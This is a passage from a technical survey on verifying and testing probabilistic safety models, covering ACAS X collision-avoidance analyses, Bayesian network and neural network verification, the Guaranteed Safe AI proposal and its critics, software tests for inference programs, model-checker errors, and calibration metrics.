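
### Learning the ranges from data

Analysts can estimate the ranges from records. If a detector failed on 10 of 500 degraded days, a standard 95% confidence interval for the daily chance of failure is 0.0096 to 0.0365. An analyst who wants 95% confidence in several intervals at once has to widen each one, and in a model with thousands of uncertain transitions, the ranges can become too wide to prove anything useful.

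*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) reduces this problem by using parameters that transitions share. In one example, a Mars rover communicates through two unreliable satellite channels. The chance of successful communication differs at every position, but it always depends on the same two unknown reliabilities, in known proportions. Each learned interval therefore limits the possible pairs of reliabilities, and only pairs that satisfy all the intervals remain. Data from one position can then narrow the range of possible success probabilities at a position the rover has never visited.

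The evaluation covered six families of models, with 100,000 simulated runs each and 99.9% confidence. The table shows the range that the data established for the probability of meeting the requirement when the controller follows the policy that is best in the true model.

| Model | States | Range with separate intervals | Range with shared parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, smallest version | 5,463 | 0.670 to 0.814 | 0.719 to 0.767 |
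| Mars rover, smallest version | 191,868 | 0 to 0.797 | 0.488 to 0.515 |
| Mars rover, largest version | 1,749,083 | 0 to 0.877 | 0.599 to 0.635 |

For the rover, nothing can be proved about the worst case using separate intervals, while shared parameters give a range only a few percentage points wide. Sharing parameters took little extra computing time, with the largest rover model taking 2,306 seconds instead of 2,169. A more precise version of the method gave slightly narrower ranges for the aircraft but did not finish within two hours on any of the rover models.

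These gains depend on knowing how the transitions are connected. Schnitzer and colleagues drew their data from models with exactly the structure the method assumed, so the results do not show what happens when that structure is wrong. The method includes a partial check. If no set of parameter values satisfies all the intervals, the data contradict the model, and at 99.9% confidence this happens to a correct model at most once in 1,000. An analyst can then go back to separate intervals, but should also ask which assumed connection is false.

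### The collision-avoidance system ACAS X

ACAS X is an unusually well-documented case because several teams have analysed it with different methods. Once a second, the system looks up the aircraft's situation in a table and may advise the pilot to climb, descend or limit a change of height. To solve the Markov decision process behind the table, the engineers worked backwards from the moment when the two aircraft would meet:

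$$T_t(s,a)=c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\min_{a'}T_{t-1}(s',a')$$

Here *T* is the expected total cost of giving advice *a* in situation *s* with *t* seconds left, *c* is the immediate cost, and *s′* is a situation that may follow. A near mid-air collision has a very high cost, and alerts and reversals of advice have lower costs. The system gives the advice with the lowest expected cost. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), the probabilities cover the other aircraft's movements and the pilot's delay, while measurement errors enter the calculation later, during the lookup.

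A probabilistic model checker can examine how this table behaves in every situation the model contains. *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Von Essen and Giannakopoulou, 2014) did this for an early published version with about 4.8 million states. Its model defines a near collision as two aircraft within 100 feet vertically when they cross. The highest probability of a near collision from any starting situation was 6.92 × 10⁻⁴. If the pilot always reacted at once, it was 2.30 × 10⁻⁸, about 30,000 times lower.

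Nearly all of the modelled risk comes from pilots reacting slowly or not at all. In the model, a pilot who is not yet following a first climb or descend advisory has a one-in-six chance of starting to follow it each second. If real pilots are slower, the true risk is higher, and examining the table cannot reveal that.

The analysis also found unintended behaviour. If two aircraft in level flight were less than 100 feet apart in height and about 12 seconds or less from meeting, the system gave no advice. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou attribute this to the chosen costs, and calculate that the chance of reaching this situation was at most 0.3%. In another sequence, the system advised the pilot to climb, cancelled the advice after two seconds, and a second later advised the pilot to descend. The costs penalised a direct switch from climbing to descending, but the short pause avoided the penalty.

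When von Essen and Giannakopoulou recomputed the engineers' table on a finer grid of heights and climb rates with the same costs, the risk of a near collision went up. The finer table got a better total score because the reduction in alerts outweighed the increase in near collisions. Engineers who refine the grid of such a model therefore need to choose the costs again.

The grid also affected the measured risk of the original table. The average probability of a near collision over a set of dangerous encounters was 4.85 × 10⁻⁴ on a grid with twice the original resolution and 2.90 × 10⁻⁴ on a much finer one. Simulating about 39 million encounters without a grid for the aircraft's movements gave an estimate between 2.48 × 10⁻⁴ and 2.58 × 10⁻⁴. A correct calculation on the coarser grid therefore gave nearly twice the risk implied by the equations that the grid approximates.

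Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, used an approach without probabilities. They worked out where the other aircraft must be for a given piece of advice to be safe, and proved in the theorem prover KeYmaera X that following such advice prevents every near collision, defined as coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The proof covers continuous movement without a grid. It assumes that the other aircraft keeps a constant vertical speed, the relative horizontal velocity is constant, and the pilot complies within a set time and with at least a set acceleration.

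They could not verify the table directly, because it divides the possible situations into more than 29 million regions and interpolates within each. Instead they compared its advice with the proven safe regions at all 648 billion combinations of values for which it stores scores. This took about eight days on a 480-core cluster. When the previous advice was "clear of conflict", the table gave advice that failed the test in about 15 billion of 196 billion situations, even though other advice would have passed.

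Most of these conflicts are less serious than they sound, because the test assumed that the pilot follows the first advice forever, whereas ACAS X often starts with mild advice and strengthens it later. A second test that allowed for a later correction found between 32 million and 899 million conflicts, depending on the assumed delay and acceleration. Not all of those are dangerous, because some safe situations fall outside the proven regions.

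In one conflict found by the comparison, an aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute towards another that is 600 feet higher and descending at 1,500. If neither changes course, the first will pass about 560 feet above the second in 20 seconds. The table's advice is "do not climb". A pilot who obeys and levels off will have a near collision unless the system corrects itself. The proof confirmed a fault that the ACAS X team had already found in simulations and was working to fix. Jeannin and colleagues describe the comparison as a thorough test rather than a verification, since it assumes perfect sensors and does not cover the values between the stored points.

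Later work relaxed the assumptions and reduced the labour. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) treats the encounter as a game in which the other aircraft makes its own choices, and proves conditions under which the first aircraft always has a manoeuvre that avoids a collision. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) generates the explicit safe regions automatically, and reports that the original proof took hundreds of hours of human work. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) reorganises one of the proofs, cutting it from more than 200 commands to 16. Shorter proofs matter because engineers have to redo them when a design changes.

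*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that the standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS in September 2018. None of the formal analyses shows that the accepted system is free of collisions. The model checking covered an early version, and the comparison with the safe regions covered only part of a later one.

### Proofs about learned models

A Bayesian network that feeds a yes-or-no decision can be turned into pure logic. Give the gas plant three detectors with independent false alarms, and keep the shutdown threshold of 0.30. The probability of a leak is about 0.001 if one detector sounds, 0.54 if two do and 0.999 if all three do. The plant therefore shuts down exactly when

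$$(A\land B)\lor(A\land C)\lor(B\land C)$$

where *A*, *B* and *C* stand for the three alarms. The probabilities have disappeared, and an engineer can read the properties of the decision from the formula. An extra alarm can never prevent a shutdown, and one dead detector cannot prevent it if the other two sound. Raising the false-alarm rate from 2% to 3% leaves the formula unchanged, so the proofs still hold.

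In *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) describe a program that automatically compiles a network and its threshold into a decision diagram, which tests one input at a time and merges branches that lead to the same decisions. Many questions that would otherwise require checking every combination of inputs then take time proportional to the size of the diagram. One of their examples predicts the party of members of the US Congress from 16 votes, which gives only 65,536 combinations, few enough for a computer to check one by one. The approach is more valuable for larger networks, but the diagram can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, at a rate that depends on how the variables are connected.

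Bayesian neural networks need another method because each weight has a probability distribution instead of a single number, to represent the uncertainty left over from training. A proof can bound the probability that a network with weights drawn from these distributions behaves safely for every input in a given region.

Suppose a network has one weight *w* and outputs *w* multiplied by the input. The weight is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, the input lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and any output below 1.5 is safe. If *w* is between 0.8 and 1.2, the output is at most 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.32, which is safe. The probability that *w* lies in this range is 0.954, which is therefore a lower bound on the probability of safe behaviour. The true probability is above 0.999, because many weights outside the range are also safe. Adding more ranges would raise the proven bound.

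Verification becomes much harder when a network has many weights. If a network has 1,000 independent weights and each is allowed to vary by two standard deviations on either side, the chance that all of them fall within their ranges is about 10⁻²⁰. Widening the ranges to four standard deviations on either side raises that chance to 94%, but it also allows more extreme outputs, which may no longer be provably safe. In *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) nevertheless obtained bounds for networks with millions of weights. Their tests covered handwritten digits and aircraft collision avoidance. In *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Batten and colleagues (2024) found better ranges of weights and improved earlier bounds by up to 40% on standard image sets.

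A high bound means that most networks consistent with the training data give a safe output for inputs in a region around a chosen input. It does not cover inputs outside that region. It also takes the distribution of the weights as given, though developers usually have to approximate it.

Verifying a controller also requires proving what happens after each output. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) does this for networks loosely modelled on ACAS X. Researchers have proposed such networks as a compact replacement for the system's large tables. The method divides the possible situations into small cells and uses a verification tool to find all the advice the network could give within each cell. A model checker then computes an upper bound on the probability of a collision, using the worst of this advice at every step. The bound holds for all situations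 in the model, but like the earlier analyses, it depends on the assumed movements of the aircraft.

### The gap between the model and the world

Verification cannot detect or correct a false assumption in the model. Suppose a gas plant has two detectors, checks them once an hour and evacuates when both sound. Steam from a pipe can set off both detectors, but an analyst leaves it out of the model and gives a false double alarm a probability of 0.0004 in each check without a leak. A model checker will correctly compute a 25% chance of at least one needless evacuation in a 30-day month. If the model includes the steam, the probability per check is 0.01, and the model checker will correctly compute that a needless evacuation within the month is almost certain.

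Ranges help only if they include the true value. An analyst who allowed the false double-alarm probability to be anywhere from 0.0002 to 0.0008 would have a seemingly cautious proof whose result was still wrong by more than a factor of ten. Evidence for the assumptions has to come from outside the proof, such as from plant records, flight data or experiments with pilots.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to base the safety of much more capable AI systems on proofs of this kind. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a design with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm, so the world model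 can be probabilistic. In ACAS X, the model of aircraft and pilots serves as the world model, and the ban on near collisions serves as the specification.

The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell are among the proposal's co-authors. Its supporters argue that tests can only sample an AI's behaviour, and that a very capable system may meet situations no tester thought of. A proof covers every situation in the world model, and other people can check it without trusting the AI or its developers. In 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency began Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme on the idea, with Dalrymple as director.

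Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that the proofs would be about symbols rather than the physical threats themselves. Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for example, would require a model of human biology far more detailed than any that exists, along with accurate data about the people who might be exposed. A faster theorem prover would not make up for the lack of such a model.

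Nora Ammann (2025), another co-author of the proposal, replies in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the approach does not need a complete model of the world. Developers could start with limited tasks for which engineers already have good models, such as running part of an electricity grid. The world model could also represent uncertainty, for example as ranges of probabilities, and the guarantee would then have to hold throughout those ranges.

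The disagreement is therefore about which dangers people can model well enough. ACAS X partly supports the defenders, since a model of two aircraft was good enough to design a system that the industry accepted. It also supports the critics, because the pilot's reaction changed the computed risk by a factor of 30,000, and a pilot following a short instruction is much easier to model than people responding to a persuasive AI. The check used by Schnitzer and colleagues can sometimes expose a false world model, but only if the data cover the situations in which the model is wrong.

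The methods are still far from what the proposal needs. The largest model in the 2026 experiments by Schnitzer and colleagues has 1.7 million states and six unknown parameters, and people supplied its structure. Abate, one of the team, also co-authored the proposal. Work on continuous models is at an earlier stage. Mallik and Žikelić, for example, use random walks. As of late 2026, there appears to be no published guarantee of the proposed kind for a general-purpose AI system.

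## Tests of the software that computes the probabilities

Software can compute a wrong probability from a correct model. If the gas-leak network is correct but a programmer forgets to divide by the probability of an alarm, the program returns 0.0095 instead of 0.32, and the plant keeps running during a possible leak. Software tests can find this mistake, but they can't find errors in the model itself, such as leaving out the steam, which would cause even a correct program to give wrong answers.

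Exact inference has one right answer, so testers can compare the program's output with a hand calculation, or with the output of a slow program that adds up the probabilities of every combination of states. Any difference larger than rounding error indicates a fault. Rounding can also cause a failure. If a network receives 110 readings that each have a probability of 0.001, the product of those probabilities is 10⁻³³⁰, which is too small for ordinary double-precision arithmetic. The computer stores it as zero and then divides zero by zero. Programmers avoid this by adding logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities.

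Approximate inference is harder to test because some error is normal. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws a long series of random samples, each dependent on the one before. Variational inference replaces the true distribution with the closest one from a simpler family. This is faster, but the result can stay wrong however long the program runs. Jarma, Dall and colleagues (2026), in *Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow*, warn that a programming error can, without crashing the program, produce a wrong distribution whose mean and histogram look plausible.

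### Simulation-based calibration

A program that estimates a detector's false-alarm rate from test records starts from a prior, which describes what the engineers believed about the rate before they saw the records. It returns samples from the posterior, which describes what they should believe afterwards. A tester can pick a rate, simulate some records and see whether the program recovers the rate. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) points out that one such trial can make a correct program look wrong or a faulty one look right. A correct 95% interval misses the true value in 5% of trials, while a program that gives far too wide an interval hardly ever misses.

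Simulation-based calibration therefore uses many trials:

1. Draw a false-alarm rate at random from the prior. This is the true value for the trial.
2. Simulate test records using that rate.
3. Run the program on the records and collect, say, 99 independent samples from the posterior.
4. Count the samples that are below the true value. This count is the rank, from 0 to 99.
5. Repeat the trial 1,000 times and draw a histogram of the ranks.

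Given the records, the true value and the samples from a correct program follow the same distribution, so the true value is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. If the tester groups the ranks in pairs, each of the 50 histogram bars should contain about 20 trials, and about 99% of the bars should contain between 10 and 32.

The shape of an uneven histogram helps to identify the fault. If the program's distributions are too narrow, the true value often lies above or below most of the samples, and the histogram is high at both ends. If they are too wide, the histogram has a hump in the middle. If the estimates are too low, high ranks are too common.

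Talts and colleagues deliberately simulated data using a prior ten times wider than the one in the program, and the histogram was high at both ends, as expected. The test also showed that a variational method in Stan, a widely used system for Bayesian modelling, gave badly biased estimates for a simple linear regression. In a model of HIV prevalence in Kenya, it revealed a slight bias in a fast approximation called INLA. They considered the bias acceptable in Kenya, where prevalence was about 5.4%, but not in a country where it was 0.1%. A safety engineer should therefore test an approximation on conditions as rare as those it must detect.

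A correct program can fail the test if its samples depend on each other, because too many ranks then fall at the ends of the range. Testers reduce this effect by keeping only samples spaced far enough apart to be nearly independent. The test can also take a long time. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, says that the method typically needs 1,000 to 10,000 simulations. If each inference takes a minute, 1,000 simulations take about 17 hours on one processor, though splitting the work among many computers shortens this.

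### Faults that leave the ranks uniform

Simulation-based calibration checks whether a program computes the posterior for its model. If the simulation and the inference program both leave out a real effect, such as steam, the ranks will still be uniform, so accuracy on real data needs separate tests.

The original version can also pass a program that ignores the data. Suppose a program always gives a 1% chance of a leak, whatever the detector reads. Leaks occur in 1% of the simulated checks and in 1% of the program's samples, so the test does not detect the fault. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) solves this by also ranking quantities that depend on the data. In the gas-leak network, one such quantity is whether the detector's reading matches the state of the plant. The reading matches the true state in 98.0% of simulated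 checks but matches the faulty program's samples in only 96.1%, so enough trials will expose the fault.

Modrák and colleagues recommend the likelihood, the probability of the data given the parameters, as a general-purpose quantity. They tested it on a model with two unknown means:

- When the program ignored all the data, the likelihood revealed the fault after a handful of simulations.
- When it ignored one of three data points, about 20 simulations were enough.
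- When it ignored one of 20 data points, the likelihood of the whole data set showed little even after 1,000 simulations. The likelihood of the missing point alone revealed the fault much sooner.

They also prove that for every wrong posterior, some data-dependent quantity would reveal the error. The quantity in the proof is the ratio of the correct posterior to the computed one, so a tester would need to know the correct posterior to use it. A program that returns the prior would pass a joint calibration test only if the tested quantities leave out the data, although *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) still states that it would pass any such test.

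Errors can also cancel out. A program might overestimate the false-alarm rate for one group of data sets and underestimate it for another, so that the combined ranks look uniform. A serious error in a small group can disappear in the average. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) therefore concentrates the test around the observed data. The method draws the true value from the posterior for those data, simulates more data from that value, and runs the program on both sets together. In a model with 50 groups of five observations, this test found a fault that the original test missed even with many simulations. In a predator-prey model, the original test reported problems that were not present for the observed data.

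The true values in this version come from the program under test. Säilynoja and colleagues consider it very unlikely that a faulty program would stay consistent as the data grow. However, a program that ignores all data would stay consistent because it returns the prior every time, so testers still need a quantity that depends on the data.

Simulation-based calibration can also help correct intervals that are too narrow. In *Approximate posterior recalibration*, Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026) deliberately made a program's distributions three times too narrow, so that a nominal 95% interval contained the true value only about 49% of the time. From the simulations, they estimated that the intervals should be 3.08 times as wide, and widening them by that factor raised the coverage to 95.1%. The correction is an average over the prior, so it does not guarantee a correct interval for a particular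 data set, and widening an interval around its mean cannot correct an error in the mean.

### Automated checks for everyday development

Developers also need quick tests that they can run after every change. Jarma and colleagues turned 17 checks from the textbook *Statistical Rethinking* into tests that pass or fail. The textbook usually leaves readers to judge the results by eye. One of the tests measures how much the posterior differs from the prior, which would detect a program that does not use its data.

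Developers can also check what the prior implies for the outcome. Suppose a developer gives the log-odds of a false alarm a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. This prior implies a 65% chance that the false-alarm rate is below 1% or above 99%, even though it looks vague.

Jarma and colleagues tried the checks on 59 models written in PyMC, a Python system for Bayesian modelling. In theory, 14 of the 17 checks can pass on one run and fail on the next with no change to the code, but most of the resulting tests were consistent. They also examined mutation testing, in which a tool plants small faults in a program to see whether its tests detect them. The faults planted by a standard Python tool did not represent those that the 17 checks are meant to detect, so a good mutation score is weak evidence that the tests would catch a wrong prior or an unused observation.

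A fault that appears in only a few runs takes many runs to find, as do rare violations in parametric Markov models. *ProbTest* (2025) presents a method of testing for such faults with statistical guarantees, so testers need not choose an arbitrary number of runs.

### Comparing systems on generated programs

A probabilistic programming system performs the inference for models that developers describe, so one fault in the system can affect every model that uses it. In *Testing Probabilistic Programming Systems*, Dutta, Legunsen and colleagues (2018) classified 118 faults in three such systems, Edward, Pyro and Stan, that the systems' developers had already fixed. They then built a tool, ProbFuzz, to find more.

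ProbFuzz fills the gaps in a model template with randomly chosen distributions, numbers and data, then translates the resulting program for each probabilistic programming system. It reports crashes, invalid numbers and answers that differ from a known result or from the other systems' answers. In one generated program, every output was seven times its input, so the estimated slope should have been 7. Edward, Pyro and the older system BUGS gave about 7, but Stan gave about 1, with some warnings.

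Using four templates and 1,000 programs per template for each system, the team found 67 new faults.

| Type of fault | Already fixed | New, from ProbFuzz |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate algorithm or distribution | 35 | 5 |
| Wrong handling of data dimensions or limits | 38 | 54 |
| Numerical error | 19 | 3 |
| Programming-language or translation error | 26 | 5 |
| Total | 118 | 67 |

Pyro accounted for 45 of the 67 faults, Edward for 16 and Stan for 6. Developers accepted 51, rejected 8 and had not decided on 7, and one was already fixed. The total mostly counts places in the code that needed a correction, and 30 of the accepted faults were in a single set of changes to PyTorch, the library beneath Pyro. The total is therefore a poor guide to how many separate mistakes the developers made. The systems have also changed since 2018.

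Faults at the limits of the data can be dangerous even when they look trivial. Some produce NaN ("not a number") instead of a probability. In most programming languages, the test "NaN is at least 0.30" is false, so a gas plant that shuts down only when the computed probability is at least 0.30 would keep running. The control program has to treat NaN as a failure of the calculation.

ProbFuzz's comparison of answers was fairly coarse. It used only the means of the distributions, and the team inspected programs when two means differed by more than 10% of their sum. A system that gave 0.29 instead of 0.32 for the probability of a leak would pass, although the error would reverse the decision made at the plant. The comparison can also miss a fault that systems share, because they may all give the same wrong answer.

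Once a program has exposed a fault, developers need a short version to investigate. Storm (Dutta, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), which is unrelated to the model checker of that name, shortens such programs automatically. On 47 failing programs, it cut the code by 49% and the number of inference steps by 96% for Stan, and by 58% and 99% for Pyro.

### How a model checker can return a wrong answer

Model checkers compute probabilities over all the behaviours of a Markov model. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) notes that they have contained programming bugs. Even a bug-free model checker can give a wrong answer if it stops calculating too early.

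Suppose a system reaches a goal state with probability 0.0000001 in each step, fails with the same probability, and otherwise stays where it is. The two outcomes are equally likely and one of them must eventually happen, so the probability of reaching the goal is 0.5. Many model checkers compute such probabilities by value iteration, which starts at 0 and repeatedly applies

$$x_{n+1}=0.0000001+0.9999998\,x_n$$

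The first step gives 0.0000001. A program that stops when a step changes the result by less than 0.000001 therefore stops after this step and reports a probability of almost zero. A relative rule, which stops the program when the change is less than a millionth of the current value, does little better. The program then runs for about 900,000 steps and returns 0.083.

Both rules fail because a small change does not mean a small error. In this model, the remaining error is always five million times the next change. If the goal state represents an accident, the model checker will report a negligible risk when the true risk is one in two. Safety models often have such small probabilities per step, especially when they divide hours of operation into seconds.

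### Two-sided bounds and careful rounding

A safer program also calculates an upper bound. It starts a second sequence at 1, applies the same equation to it, and stops only when the two sequences are close together.

| Steps | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000001 | 0.9999999 |
| 1 million | 0.091 | 0.909 |
| 10 million | 0.432 | 0.568 |
| 66 million | 0.499999 | 0.500001 |

After one step, the gap is so wide that the answer is still almost entirely unknown. Closing it takes 66 million steps, so solving the equation directly is better for a model this small.

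Choices in a model can prevent the upper bound from falling to the true probability. Suppose technicians can leave a degraded detector on a shelf, where its condition cannot change, or put it back into use, where it fails before repair with probability 0.022. The highest probability of failure, *x*, then satisfies *x* = max(*x*, 0.022). The true answer is 0.022, but 1 also satisfies the equation, so an upper bound that starts at 1 stays there. To prevent this, the program has to find groups of states in which the system can remain forever and merge each group into one state before it computes the bound.

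Rounding can also cause errors. Single-precision arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits, stores 0.9999998 as roughly 0.99999982. Solving the equation with that number gives 0.56 instead of 0.5. Double precision removes most of this error, but a large calculation still rounds many times.

Exact arithmetic stores probabilities as fractions and so avoids rounding errors, but the fractions in a large model can become very long and slow to process. Directed rounding is usually faster. The program computes a lower and an upper bound for each probability, rounding the lower bound down and the upper bound up so that the true value stays between them.

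### Certificates that another program can check

Some model checkers produce a certificate with each answer, like the supermartingale certificate for the degraded detector, so that a separate program can check the result. To prove that the probability of reaching the goal is at most *u*, it is enough here to show that

$$0.0000001+0.9999998\,u\le u$$

A value of 0.5000001 passes. The early answer of 0.0000001 fails, because the left side is about 0.0000002. The check takes one multiplication, one addition and one comparison, even if finding the bound took millions of steps. The checking program is also much shorter than the model checker, so it is easier to review or prove correct, but it still needs exact arithmetic or directed rounding.

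For a lower bound, the certificate must also show that the system cannot get stuck in a loop. If a state leads only back to itself, its equation is *x* = *x*, and a claimed probability of 1 satisfies it even though the system never reaches the goal from that state.

Baier and colleagues describe earlier certificates for upper and lower bounds that come with a formally verified checker. Their own method covers several requirements at once, for example that a server answers every request with probability above 0.9 and fails with probability below 0.01. It can also extract a small part of the model that is enough to prove the result, which helps an engineer understand the result. *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* (Baier, Cauquil and colleagues, 2026) extends certificates to systems with an opponent, with a tool that is so far a proof of concept.

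### Adapting the tests to safety

For a safety-critical model, a separate team can write a second implementation from the model's written description, without seeing the original code, and compare the results. The second implementation should use a different method and different libraries where possible. For the gas-leak network, a spreadsheet that adds up all four combinations of leak and alarm is enough. Simulation-based calibration already compares two implementations, because the simulator and the inference program both contain the model. A mismatch does not show which implementation is wrong. If the same person wrote both and misread 0.02 as 0.03, the two will agree and the comparison will miss the error.

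Testers can also concentrate on inputs near the decision threshold. Only about 29 in 1,000 simulated gas checks have an alarm, so a general test mostly covers cases where the plant should obviously keep running. Modrák and colleagues show that a correct program produces uniform ranks within any group of data sets, so a tester can keep only the checks with an alarm. Collecting 1,000 of them takes about 34,000 simulated checks. The tester must select them by the detector's reading, because selecting by whether there was a leak would make even a correct program fail.

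A tester can also change the model slightly so that the correct probability falls just above or just below the threshold. With a false-alarm rate of 0.0223, the probability of a leak after an alarm is 0.3009, and the plant should shut down. Raising the rate to 0.0224 lowers the probability to 0.2999, so the plant should keep running. A program that gets both decisions right is accurate enough to distinguish the two cases, at least for this network.

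Finally, the decision rule can allow for error in the computation. If a program estimates a probability from *n* independent samples, the chance that the estimate is too low by ε or more is at most δ when

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For an error of 0.01 and a chance of one in a million, this requires about 69,000 samples. The plant then shuts down when the estimate reaches 0.29 instead of 0.30. If the model's true answer is 0.30 or more, sampling error will keep the plant running at most once in a million such cases. The formula does not apply directly to Markov chain Monte Carlo, whose samples depend on each other. With a model checker, engineers should compare the upper bound on the risk, not the midpoint between the bounds, with the permitted limit.

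## Tests of accuracy and calibration on data

Software can carry out a model's calculations correctly and still give probabilities that do not match what happens. To check the probabilities, testers need cases with known outcomes, such as past alarms that inspectors followed up.

### Held-out data and cross-validation

A model usually performs better on the records used to build it than on new ones, because it has fitted some of the random quirks in the original records along with the real patterns. This is called overfitting. To measure performance fairly, developers hold back some records, build the model from the rest, and test it on the records they held back.

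When records are scarce, developers often use cross-validation instead. They divide the records into, say, ten parts and build the model ten times, each time leaving out a different part and testing on it, so every record is used for testing once. Strictly, the result describes the method of building the model, because the model put into service is usually an eleventh, built from all the records.

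The data used to build a model and the data used to test it have to be independent. If a detector stores a reading every minute and a leak lasts an hour, a random split puts readings from the same leak into both sets. The test can then overstate how well the model recognises new leaks. Developers can prevent this by keeping all the readings from one leak in the same set.

No way of splitting the records can reveal a fault that they all share. The gas plant's staff log short leaks as false alarms, so the wrong labels appear in all ten parts, and a model that reproduces them scores well. Douthwaite also mentions that cross-validation misses some human biases in the development process and generally misses changes over time in what is being modelled. He would accept it as the sole test only for the least critical models. Cross-validation also cannot replace data from a new site where the model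 will be used.

### Ranking cases with the ROC curve

Accuracy, the share of cases that a model classifies correctly, is a poor measure for rare events. A program that never reported a leak would be right in 99% of the plant's checks. Douthwaite describes the opposite fault, a model that diagnoses every patient as ill, and writes that its accuracy can be 100%. But the 100% is the model's sensitivity, the share of ill patients it detects. Its accuracy would equal the share of patients who are ill.

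A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the two kinds of error separately. For every possible threshold, it plots the sensitivity against the false-positive rate, which is the share of cases without the condition that the model wrongly flags. The area under the curve (AUC) measures discrimination, which is how well the model ranks cases with the condition above those without it. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

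The AUC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so it cannot show whether any of them is right. After two alarms at the gas plant, for example, the network with steam gives a leak probability of 0.48 and the one without it gives 0.96. Both networks rank two alarms above one and one above none, so both have an AUC of 0.992.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, show that AUC does not measure calibration. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then get advice against advanced surgery.

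### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives a probability of 0.3, the event happens in 30%. Van Calster and colleagues distinguish four levels of this, each stricter than the last:

- The average probability matches the overall event rate.
- The probabilities are also, on average, neither too extreme nor too close together.
- At every stated probability, the observed frequency matches.
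- The match holds for every combination of the model's inputs. They consider this unachievable in practice.

ADNEX is a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. One study tested it on 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. The model ranked the women well by risk, with an AUC of 0.91, but it underestimated their risk, as there were 23% more cancers than its probabilities implied.

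A reliability diagram shows where such errors occur. The tester groups the cases by predicted probability and plots the observed event rate in each group against the average predicted probability. A calibrated model gives points near the diagonal. ADNEX's curve was almost entirely above the diagonal, so the model underestimated the risk across nearly the whole range.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number:

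$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\left|\bar p_b-\bar y_b\right|$$

Here *n_b* is the number of cases in group *b*, *p̄_b* is their average stated probability and *ȳ_b* is their event rate. The ECE depends on how the cases are grouped. Suppose a model gives 1,000 checks a leak probability of 0.02 and another 1,000 a probability of 0.08, and there are 60 leaks in the first set and 40 in the second. With one group from 0 to 0.10, the average probability and the leak rate are both 0.05, so the ECE is zero. With two groups divided at 0.05, it is 0.04. The single group also hides the model's ranking error, which is that it gave the higher probability to the set with fewer leaks.

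A smoothed calibration curve doesn't require grouping the predictions, but its shape depends on how much the tester smooths it. Van Calster and colleagues advise against relying on a significance test for calibration, because a badly calibrated model can pass if the sample is small, and a trivial error can make a well-calibrated model fail if the sample is very large.

A low ECE is also easy to get without any skill. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a language model that always states a confidence equal to its overall accuracy has an ECE of zero, even though its confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A gas-leak model that gave a probability of 1% at every check would also have an ECE of zero if leaks were present at 1% of checks.

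### Scores that reward honest probabilities

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. If the true chance of an event is *q* and the model gives *p*, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The first term is zero only when *p* = *q*, and the second does not depend on the model. A forecaster who wants the best expected score therefore has to state the probability they believe. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

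Many natural measures of accuracy can give a false probability a better expected score than the true one. Suppose the true chance of a leak is 0.32 and the tester scores the absolute difference between probability and outcome, so that lower scores are better. Stating 0.32 gives an expected score of about 0.44, while stating 0 gives 0.32, so the forecaster does best by stating 0. Under the Brier score, which squares the difference, stating 0.32 gives about 0.22 and stating 0 still gives 0.32, so the true probability scores better.

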